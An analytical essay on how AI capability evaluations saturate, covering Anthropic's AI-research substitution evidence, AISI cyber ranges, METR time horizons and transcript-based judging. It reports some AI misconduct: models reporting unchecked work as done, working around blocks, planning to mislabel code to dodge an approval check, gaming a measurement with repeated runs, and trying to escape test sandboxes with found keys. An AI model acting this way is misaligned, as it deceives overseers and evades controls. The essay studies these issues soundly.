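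Of 18 staff surveyed, 1 thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher, and 4 gave it a 50 percent chance of doing so after three months of further work. Anthropic suspected that a follow-up conversation would lower these numbers, as happened with Opus 4.6 in February, but it didn't hold one. If the five were different people, 28 percent gave a positive answer, against 31 percent for Opus 4.6 before its follow-up. Mythos Preview was far stronger on most other measures, so either staff had raised their standard for an entry-level researcher as the models improved, or the survey was too small to detect the improvement.

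The higher threshold made mostly negative survey answers easier to use as evidence against substitution, because a model that can't replace junior researchers can't replace senior ones. But mostly positive answers would no longer show that a model had crossed the threshold. The answers are also weak evidence of whether a model is speeding up progress. Anthropic reported no replacement survey for Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

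### A bend in the trend line

To check whether the pace of model improvement has changed, Anthropic adapted a public index from Epoch AI. The adapted index uses item response theory to place about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks on a single scale. Anthropic plots its own models that set new highs, picks a break point, and fits one straight line to the models before it and another to those after. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one, so it is 1 if the pace hasn't changed and 2 if it has doubled.

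For Mythos Preview, the ratio ranged from just under a doubling (1.86) to far more than a doubling (4.3), depending on which of three break points was used.

The range is wide partly because the index also has a ceiling problem. Most of the available benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depended heavily on a few hard ones. Anthropic measures the uncertainty by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and the error bars for Mythos Preview were large. It also warned that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

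If Mythos Preview had started a feedback loop, later models should have landed further and further above the old trend line. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was above the line by about the same margin as Mythos Preview, and concluded that the earlier jump had shifted the line upward without making it steeper.

However, two months was too short for a strong test of whether progress had sped up. On this scale, Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, is set at 130. Mythos Preview scored 158.9 in April 2026, a rise of about 1.3 points a month. At that rate Mythos 5 should have gained about 2.6 points by June, and at double the rate about 5.2. It gained 2.4, for a score of 161.3, with a 95 percent interval from 157.3 to 165.4. That interval includes the score of about 164 expected at double the rate.

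By September the evidence was somewhat better. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0, with an interval from 158.2 to 169.0, while five months at a doubled pace would have produced a score of around 171. The comparison is rough because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks. One refit lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.3 to 159.5, a change nearly as large as that model's lead over Mythos Preview.

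Even a perfectly steady rate of progress would not by itself show that AI isn't speeding up research. Anthropic argued in April that if overall progress isn't accelerating, AI can't be accelerating it, but that holds only if nothing else is slowing progress down. In September the company said its use of recent models had been a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress. If that rate would otherwise have fallen by half, the models were making research twice as fast as it would have been without them, even though the overall rate stayed constant.

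### People or models

Since the slope ratio for Mythos Preview was compatible with a doubling, Anthropic's conclusion depended on what had caused the bend. Anthropic interviewed the people responsible for the gains and concluded that the weaker models of the time had not helped them significantly. It called this its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, and gave outside reviewers more information.

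The interviews could have led to the opposite conclusion if researchers had credited a model with the main ideas. In the first weeks of internal use, there were several claims that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up on each and found that the contribution was real but smaller or different than first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. As with the staff survey, the company investigated only the positive claims and acknowledged that this introduces some bias.

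A developer relying on the index would also learn one generation late that a feedback loop had begun. The bend reflects work that went into building Mythos Preview, so any help from AI came from earlier models. The index can show a model's own effect on research only once its successors exist.

Productivity estimates are available sooner. Staff using Opus 4.6 estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling. Staff using Mythos Preview estimated that they were, on average, about four times as productive as with no AI. Anthropic argued that this gain had less than doubled the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

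Anthropic didn't publish its calculation, but a simple version shows that the result depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Suppose progress grows in proportion to output raised to some power. If a 40-fold gain in output would only double progress, the power is about 0.19, and a 4-fold gain speeds progress up by a factor of 1.3. If the power were 0.5, a 4-fold gain would double progress, and Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold. With Anthropic's 40-fold figure, staff would have to report doing a year of unaided work in about six working days before their answers contradicted the claim.

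The estimates may also be too high. METR told Anthropic in September that it suspected staff had overestimated their gains from Mythos Preview. If they did, the company's conclusion is more likely to be right.

For later models, Anthropic combined such estimates with records of how much staff used the models and what they produced, but published little of this evidence. In July it did describe a sign that would have counted against its view. If Opus 5 were a bigger practical advance than its scores suggested, staff should have adopted it more eagerly than the internal figures showed.

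### Failures from daily work, and one officer's judgment

Anthropic's main reason for its conclusion is that staff have used each model extensively and it doesn't seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. For Mythos Preview, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the safety officer who shares the final decision with the chief executive, made this judgment after talking to staff and watching research get done. Anthropic admitted that the basis for this view is hard to show outsiders, because the model does very well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test.

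With no whole-task test, examples of failures are meant to fill the gap. In one, Mythos Preview had been speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeats of identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded one outlier as a new best. In another, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model gave two confident, contradictory answers before the user told it to run a test, which took a moment.

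With Mythos 5, Anthropic added a denominator by drawing its examples from 886 day-to-day uses:

| Problem | Uses out of 886 |
|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or checked when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

In the first group, Mythos 5 was monitoring a software release, checked for only one kind of error, and reported no sign of errors. It later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. In the third group, it planned to label its own code as a person's work so that the change would need one approval instead of two, but a permission check stopped it.

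These mistakes would get a human colleague into trouble, but a search for errors will find some in anybody's work. Anthropic had Claude search the transcripts for problems, including mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make, but didn't run the same search on people's work. Without that comparison, the 8 percent or so of uses in the table can't show how far Mythos 5 was from the standard. Anthropic also described four sessions of roughly typical value, most of which went well.

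The failures are also better evidence about whether a model can replace a researcher than about how much it can speed one up. A model that misleads its user in one task out of twenty is a poor replacement, but it may still save the researcher a lot of time.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave no examples or counts of the model's weaknesses. It said the model still stated guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was, but that its weaknesses were more modest than those of some earlier models. So Anthropic published less evidence as the weaknesses shrank. The company has never said what the officer would have to observe to reach the opposite conclusion on substitution, though it has said staff would readily notice an extreme, specialised ability in a core area of AI research.

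### New tests with room for higher scores

Anthropic has since built another component test, CoBench. It gives a model the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they stood at a past moment, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A second model grades the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

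This is a rule-out test of the original kind, and its result could have contradicted the company's claim. But it covers only diagnosis, and the bar is Anthropic's own estimate. Elicitation is also a problem. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for such work. Anthropic suggested that Mythos 5.1 may have cut its investigations short.

Outside testers ran into the same shortage of hard tasks. One group, which Anthropic didn't name, gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five insights. The model found four, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Based on a simpler version of the task, the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and test those four. They attributed the model's failure to find the fifth to poor judgment about which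 ideas were good, weak testing of hypotheses and a lack of time. They also cautioned that the problem was unusually easy to automate, because it was well defined and gave quick feedback.

In June, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to establish an upper bound on the model's ability, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. METR also noticed that the model sometimes misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. Based partly on further information from Anthropic, METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

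In September METR reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, this time relying mainly on material from Anthropic, the developer. This included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also used a source it could not disclose to become more confident about the model's upper limit. METR's agreement therefore gives only limited reassurance to an outsider who doubts Anthropic's account.

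METR ran three tests of its own on Mythos 5.1. On one, a race to train a small language model on a tight budget, the model did much better than Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The other two, an open-ended research project with a written report and an assessment of conceptual arguments, required more judgment, and the model performed below expert level on both. METR expects real AI research to depend heavily on such judgment, since feedback on a research idea is often slow and expensive. Expert-level results on those two tests would have removed most of METR's own evidence that Mythos 5.1 couldn't do the job.

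## When end-to-end tests also reach their ceiling

Google's claim in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro was below the company's cyber threshold rested on the model failing all 13 of Google's hardest challenges, which simulate whole attacks. Once a model passes such tests, they can no longer support that claim. Two organisations have run long tests on enough models to show how soon that can happen. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, lets models attack simulated company networks. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then gives the same tasks to models. During 2026 both had trouble finding tasks hard enough to put an upper limit on the newest models' abilities.

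### The UK's simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges are simulated networks that security experts build from virtual machines. In the earlier ranges, the experts also planted a chain of weaknesses, so a model could reach each step only after finishing the one before. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the main range, The Last Ones, as 32 steps across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A smaller range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system in 7 steps.

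The score is the number of steps a model finishes, so AISI can rank two models that both fail to finish all 32. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. But the steps come in a fixed order, so a model that gets stuck early never shows whether it could do the later ones. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April 2026 because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* acknowledges that this failure isn't evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

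Scores also depend on the budget. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (word fragments) per run, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Scores rose by a similar amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, and they were still rising at the largest budgets. A failure at 100 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that an attacker spending ten times as much would also fail.

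The table gives AISI's results by month of publication.

| Published | Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
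| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The rise from 3 to 6 complete runs between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which is some evidence that it was better. By July, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing The Last Ones.

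AISI had predicted in April that ranges without defences would stop distinguishing between the strongest models, and it then built harder ones. The hardest of these, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed its security design. AISI did not plant a route through the network, so models had to find their own.

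On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved the range in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards switched off. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run stopped because of an unrelated technical fault. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

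The five hours in that headline were GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI had spent. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) objects that this compares building a test with passing it. A useful comparison would need the time human attackers take.

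### From no solves to every solve

The score on Zero Energy went from none to all between GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. No model that AISI reported scored in between. Scores changed very differently on the biology question sets. On the virology troubleshooting questions, for example, they rose slowly over a year, and developers could watch them approach and pass a threshold.

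Scores on whole-task tests jump because gains in reliability compound across steps. On a 32-step range with independent steps, going from 90 to 99.5 percent reliability per step would raise the share of runs completed from 3 to 85 percent. Partial credit makes the jump on The Last Ones less abrupt. Zero Energy has no planned route, so there is no fixed list of steps to count and partial progress is much harder to score.

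The small number of ranges makes this worse. GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the top of The Last Ones and zero on Zero Energy, so its ability lies somewhere in a wide gap that neither range measures. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder but can't quantify the difference. It also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded on Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

If a model succeeds in all twelve runs, the 95 percent lower bound on its true success rate is 78 percent, by the same rule that gives an upper bound of 22 percent after twelve failures. For eleven successes in eleven runs, the lower bound is 76 percent. The success rates therefore don't distinguish the two Astra models, although the newer one was clearly faster and cheaper.

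A new range also takes so long to build that it starts to go out of date before it is finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February estimate that the length of hacking tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, and reports that models released since then had beaten that trend. At that rate, the length of the tasks models can handle would about double during a five-month construction project. Designers would have to make the range much too hard for current models, which would all get the same score of zero until models caught up.

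### What a solved range leaves open

Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but it had no security team and no AI system responding to intrusions. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a real team a long time to notice the intrusion and cut the attacker off. The test provides no evidence about whether the model could avoid detection or keep its access once someone started looking. AISI's earlier ranges were even more lenient, with no defensive tools and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms.

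Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists further differences from a real company that AISI itself set out:

- The network was small and entirely on the premises, while most organisations rely on cloud services.
- It had no real users.
- AISI turned off one set of Windows protections because it did not work well inside the simulation.
- The software lacked the latest security updates.
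- The goal was a narrow one, administrative control of the systems in the research division.

Some of these differences made the attack easier, but others may have made it harder. A small, clean network gives an attacker less to search, but also fewer forgotten machines and careless employees to exploit.

A setup error mattered more. It gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login details. AISI treats the runs as if the attacker already had a foothold, so the runs didn't test breaking in from outside. The next version of the range will test outside and inside starts separately.

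The result still rules out the claim that these models cannot attack a hardened network without help, and AISI considers it support for OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cyber. A perfect score on a component battery could not have done either. AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", and it is still a matter of judgment whether the models could attack defended targets and how much harder a network they could handle.

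RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators include environments with active defenders, and AISI has said it is working on them. This would make the tests more realistic but their results harder to interpret. A model's score would depend partly on how good the defenders were, so a developer could not easily compare a model tested against a strong team in March with one tested against a weaker team in June.

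### How METR measures a time horizon

The longest of METR's tasks are whole jobs in software engineering, machine learning or security, though none are harmful projects. METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates. A model then attempts every task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits its S-shaped curve to the results, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

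The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR brackets a model's ability between easy tasks it can solve and hard ones it can't. The method therefore needs tasks that the model fails. When Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR had few left to set the upper limit.

The estimate then becomes unstable, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of 8-hour tasks and 70 percent of 16-hour tasks. Extending an S-shaped curve through those two points, with length measured in doublings, gives a 50 percent time horizon of about 48 hours. If the model had succeeded on 75 percent of the 16-hour tasks, the same method would give about 226 hours. With 20 tasks of each length, one extra success would cause this change. METR's fit is steadier because it uses all its tasks, but it also has to extrapolate when the 50 percent point lies near or beyond the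 longest tasks.

### Too few long tasks

METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the tasks behind its original estimates had mostly taken people eight hours or less, so it had to build new ones. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the enlarged suite has about 230 tasks, which take from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. According to the same note, the uncertainty from the choice of tasks is often a factor of two in each direction.

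For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated. In January, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, but by March she thought her software forecasts "much too conservative" (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She also pointed out that human times for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured. So the part of the scale that now matters most has the fewest tasks and the least reliable task lengths.

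*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, argued that METR's chart was cut off at the top and that Opus 4.6 could be a year ahead of the trend line without the test showing it. This is a fair point about the upper limit, and METR came to a similar position two months later, when it posted its notice that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

Longer tasks take more work to make, mainly because people have to do them first. Timing three successful attempts at a 40-hour task takes at least 120 hours of professional work, plus the time spent on failed attempts. Measuring high reliability would take far more work. METR estimates that finding a model's 99 percent horizon, the task length it completes 99 percent of the time, would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, almost none of them broken. If 2 percent of the tasks were impossible, no model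 could score above 98 percent, and METR would have to record every model's 99 percent horizon as zero. For tasks of around 12 hours, timing one person on each of the 300 would take 3,600 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Its title also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace, in about seven months models would have an even chance of completing a task that takes a person a month. METR would need to time several people on such tasks well before then.

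In one of the open-ended additions, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. That test has plenty of headroom, but its grades depend on the opinions of the people grading it.

The trend is more trustworthy than the estimate for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. This is reassuring for someone forecasting progress, but much less so for a developer deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold, because that decision depends on that model's horizon.

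AISI had the same trouble with its time horizon for hacking, which uses shorter, self-contained tasks. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. The later version of Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens because success rates without the cap are too high to calculate a time horizon. The cap lets AISI compare models over time, but the results understate what the models can do, so a developer couldn't safely use the resulting figure in an inability claim.

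### The replacement tests of summer 2026

By July there was a general shortage of hard hacking tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quoted a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in ...". David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said its AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks, using extra training and human expertise. He wants the next tests to measure longer attacks in environments that resemble real systems, and to record how much effort or money each attack takes.

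Several groups were already building replacements. In late June, Irregular, a testing lab that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments, released a benchmark that tests whether models can reach an attacker's objectives, such as getting into a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the testing company Vals AI were developing similar benchmarks. Anthropic was working with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others on a standard measure of how much harm a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) makes possible, but that measure evaluates safeguards, so it can't replace a test of what the model can do. US federal agencies had until 1 August to set up a classified process for assessing frontier models.

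Irregular's tests have since shown what replacements can and can't do. Its FrontierCyber suite uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and sorts challenges into four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

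The suite separates the two models well and has a lot of headroom. Its difficulty labels are less convincing, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Because the labels don't match how hard the challenges were for these models, it is risky to rely on the Elite level to judge how far a model is from dangerous capability.

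Irregular also has a whole-operation test, *CyScenarioBench*, in which a model must choose an order of work and recover from its own errors in scenarios with several phases and branching paths. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59 percent on it, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 27 percent. Irregular argues that single-task tests hide failures to combine skills and "therefore underestimate operational risk". They do hide such failures, but that would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Single-task tests underestimate risk only when a model can do the whole job and the tests can't show it, which better describes the ceiling problem. Irregular published a draft method for scoring whole operations in *Introducing SOLVE+*, citing the saturation of benchmarks for specific tasks.

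More realistic tests also make models harder to contain, because making a range resemble a live company means connecting it to more systems, and each connection is another possible way out. Slater told Axios that models were trying to break out of his company's isolated test environments using access keys they found there.

No model has yet scored above zero on the Elite level of Irregular's suite, but developers who cite this as evidence of inability may find that it doesn't hold for their next model. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored zero on the Zero Energy range, and its successor solved it in every completed run.

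## Recovering information from tests that models already pass

Getting more information from existing component tests would be quicker and cheaper than building another range like Zero Energy. Each attempt produces a transcript and has a cost and a running time, but a pass/fail score leaves out all three.

### Judging models by how they solved a task

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and several other institutions, offers the best evidence that a passed test still contains useful information. The researchers recreated saturation from old results. They grouped models by half-year of release and used each group as reference models for the next. If the three strongest reference models had all solved a task, it went into a saturated set. The remaining tasks formed a harder set. The goal was to predict each new model's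 ability on the harder set, as estimated with item response theory.

The prediction methods received up to 100 saturated tasks in each of four domains and nothing from the harder set. They received only the transcripts in which a model had found the right answer on its first attempt, so every model had a perfect score in this data.

The sixteen new models all have open weights, because the researchers wanted to read each model's full reasoning. Eight came out in the second half of 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2, GLM-4.5, GLM-4.7, a Qwen3 model and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. The other eight came out in the first half of 2026: GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.5, Kimi K2.6, two newer Qwen models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Google's Gemma 4.

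The researchers tried four methods. One counted surface features such as length, hedging words and tool calls. Another turned each transcript into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. In the third, an AI judge read one transcript at a time and rated the model from 1 to 10. In the fourth, pairwise judging, the judge read two correct solutions to the same task and tried to pick the one from the more capable model.

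To turn pairwise preferences into ability estimates, the researchers first had the judge compare reference models with each other and measured how often it preferred the stronger one. Suppose that when two models differ by one unit of ability, the judge prefers the stronger one 73 percent of the time, which is a log-odds of 1. If a new model wins 88 percent of its comparisons with a reference model, a log-odds of 2, the method places it two units above that reference model.

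The baseline used only the saturated scores, which were all perfect, so it estimated that every new model had the average ability of the reference models. Its mean squared error was 1.37, about 5.3 times that of pairwise judging (0.26). The other three methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none beat the baseline significantly on the researchers' main test, which also penalises unstable predictions. On squared error alone, embeddings and single ratings beat it significantly, but not by much.

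| Domain | Tests | Baseline error | Pairwise judging error | Judging error as a share of baseline, strict version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | GPQA-Diamond, ARC-Challenge, Humanity's Last Exam | 0.65 | 0.21 | 118% |
| Mathematics | MMLU-Pro, AIME, APEX, Humanity's Last Exam | 1.32 | 0.42 | 81% |
| Coding | AgentBench OS, SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench | 2.14 | 0.14 | 19% |
| Cyber | Cybench, InterCode | 1.39 | 0.26 | 40% |

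The last column comes from a stricter version of the experiment, in which the saturated set contained only tasks that every reference model and every new model had solved. This is closer to a battery at its ceiling. Judging still worked in coding and cyber, but in science it did no better than the baseline.

The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that new models are no better than old ones. A forecaster could have assumed that the early 2026 models would improve on their predecessors by as much as the late 2025 models had. Based on the paper's ability estimates, that assumption would have cut the baseline's error about eightfold in coding and nearly sevenfold in cyber. For the same models, pairwise judging cut the error about fifteenfold in coding and more than eightfold in cyber. The comparison is rough because the ability estimates use all the tasks, while the judging errors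 use only the harder ones. Judging still has the lower error, but by much less than a factor of 5.3.

### Which parts of a transcript matter

The researchers removed parts of the transcripts and repeated the judging. Hiding the model's reasoning raised the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding, from 0.20 to 0.75 in cyber and from 0.27 to 0.94 in science, but did not change it significantly in mathematics. Hiding the tool calls raised the cyber error from 0.20 to 0.79 but made no difference in coding. The models' messages to users carried no measurable information in any domain.

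Position within the transcript mattered less. In coding and mathematics, deleting the first, middle or last third caused no significant loss. In cyber, the last third mattered most and was the only third that beat the baseline on its own.

This is useful to developers, who can read their own models' reasoning when outsiders can't. Outsiders can still make some use of the method, which also beat the baseline in coding on six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, when the judge couldn't see their reasoning. Coding transcripts also predicted hacking ability almost as well as cyber transcripts did, so harmless programming tasks might help track this dangerous skill.

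### Transcripts as evidence in a safety claim

A trend line can't be used to predict which models will break the trend. A judge reading transcripts could in principle identify them, but this method failed badly the one time the experiment contained such a break. That was in early 2025, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in the data. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the measured mathematical ability of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for those five, against 0.24 for the three ordinary models released in the same half-year. Across all eight, judging had a larger error than the baseline (3.97 against 3.41).

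The unfamiliar reasoning text caused only part of the error. When the researchers hid it, the error for the reasoning models fell to 3.37, which is still large. In the same half-year, the error for science was lower, at 0.65 against a baseline of 1.16.

For an inability claim, the worst error a method can make is to underestimate a new kind of model. The design makes this error more likely because it pulls each estimate towards the average of the reference models, and pulls harder when the judge's preferences are uninformative. However, the error did not grow as models moved further above the strongest reference model in the two most recent half-years. So the method seems to work for models that improve on their predecessors in familiar ways, but to fail for models that improve in new ways. A developer can't always tell in advance which kind of model it has built.

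A judge can also mistake thoroughness for ability. In one example the researchers published, a judge preferred GLM-5.2's solution to a physics question because it included a full derivation, but missed a slip in that derivation in both rounds of comparison. A model trained to write tersely, or one sandbagging by keeping its solutions plain, might therefore look weaker than it is. Collecting more transcripts doesn't reliably fix this, because the judge's bias was larger than the random error in some settings.

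The margin is wide even in ordinary conditions. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, the cyber error of 0.26 means that a model's predicted ability would have to be about 0.8 units below a danger level before a developer could be 95 percent confident that the model was below it. These models gained roughly that much on average in cyber between late 2025 and early 2026. The developer would also have to know where the danger level is on the scale, which nobody knows.

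Pairwise judging therefore makes it possible to rank models again, at least in coding and cyber, and it costs only $55 to $105 for a half-year's worth of models. If a judge found a new model's solutions far stronger than its predecessor's, evaluators would also have good reason to distrust an inability claim. Finding no such gap would give little reassurance about a new kind of model, and even less in biology, where most component tests are sets of questions like those in the science domain.

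### Scores with room above the expert

Many tests measure a quantity but don't report it. In one task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, a model must speed up a slow database query. The test times the new query but reports only whether it met a time limit.

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) calculated how much information is lost when scores are reduced to pass or fail. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, in which a better solution earns a higher score. On contest scores, the top ten models fall into three statistically distinct groups. When a pass meant beating the median human, all ten models tied on the same tasks with the same answers. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newer models into two groups, but it gave 89 percent of the older models zero on every task.

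Their remedy is a graded score. For a program's speed, it is:

score = log(model's speedup) / log(expert's speedup)

Suppose an expert halves a program's running time. A model's version scores 0 if it only matches the original's speed, 1 if it matches the expert's, 2 if it is four times as fast as the original, and 3 if it is eight times as fast. Dong and colleagues cap the score at 3 so that a few tasks can't dominate the average. The cap is still a ceiling, but a much higher one, and they recommend replacing the expert reference when models often reach it.

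Three models that tied on 13 re-run Terminal-Bench tasks differed greatly in what they achieved. On one task, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5's median speedup was 10.9, compared with 1.3 for the other two.

Other designers choose scores that reach their ceiling sooner. The main score in *Accelerate Bench* (2026) is the fraction of running time saved, so a twofold speedup earns 0.5, a tenfold one 0.9 and a hundredfold one 0.99. *OWE-Bench* (2026), which covers open-ended engineering, sets 100 percent at an estimate of what current technology can achieve.

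A high score on an open-ended scale may also come from exploiting the test. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) found extreme speedups that depended on quirks of the evaluator. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a useful check that counts a faster kernel as cheating if less than half of its speedup remains in a real training run.

Graded scores make a test useful again for ruling out dangerous capabilities only if someone can say what score a dangerous model would need. OpenAI's Critical biology tests already have both a graded score and such a bar, and GPT-6 Astra missed the bar on each test. Without such a bar, a graded score can only rank models. On Anthropic's kernel task, for example, speedups kept rising after models had passed the highest mark, but no larger speedup corresponds to replacing a research team.

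Many component tests also have no measurement finer than pass or fail. Dong and colleagues found that only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks had a quantity that pass/fail scoring discarded, and none of the 80 tasks they sampled from three other benchmarks did. A hidden string in a hacking puzzle, for example, is either found or not, although a test can award credit for intermediate stages, as ExploitBench does.

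Systems can also tie well below a test's maximum score. The top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, each solve 76 to 80 percent of the tasks and are statistically tied. Lenient grading is part of the cause, since stricter checks reject about 18 percent of the typical system's accepted fixes. When Dong and colleagues applied those checks to the top 30 systems, the leading group shrank from 23 to five. Better graders can thus recover some ranking information without new tasks, although the order of closely ranked systems remained mostly noise.

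### First tries instead of best tries

Changing the scoring rule takes almost no work if a developer has kept its records. Best-of-many scoring raises results, so counting only first tries lowers scores and creates headroom, unless the model already succeeds on every first try.

The extra headroom from first-try scoring may not last. *Section 3*, a digest of the cyber results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives first-try scores on a 35-puzzle subset of Cybench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.89, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.96, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 1.00. The scores separated the first three models but couldn't show that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6.

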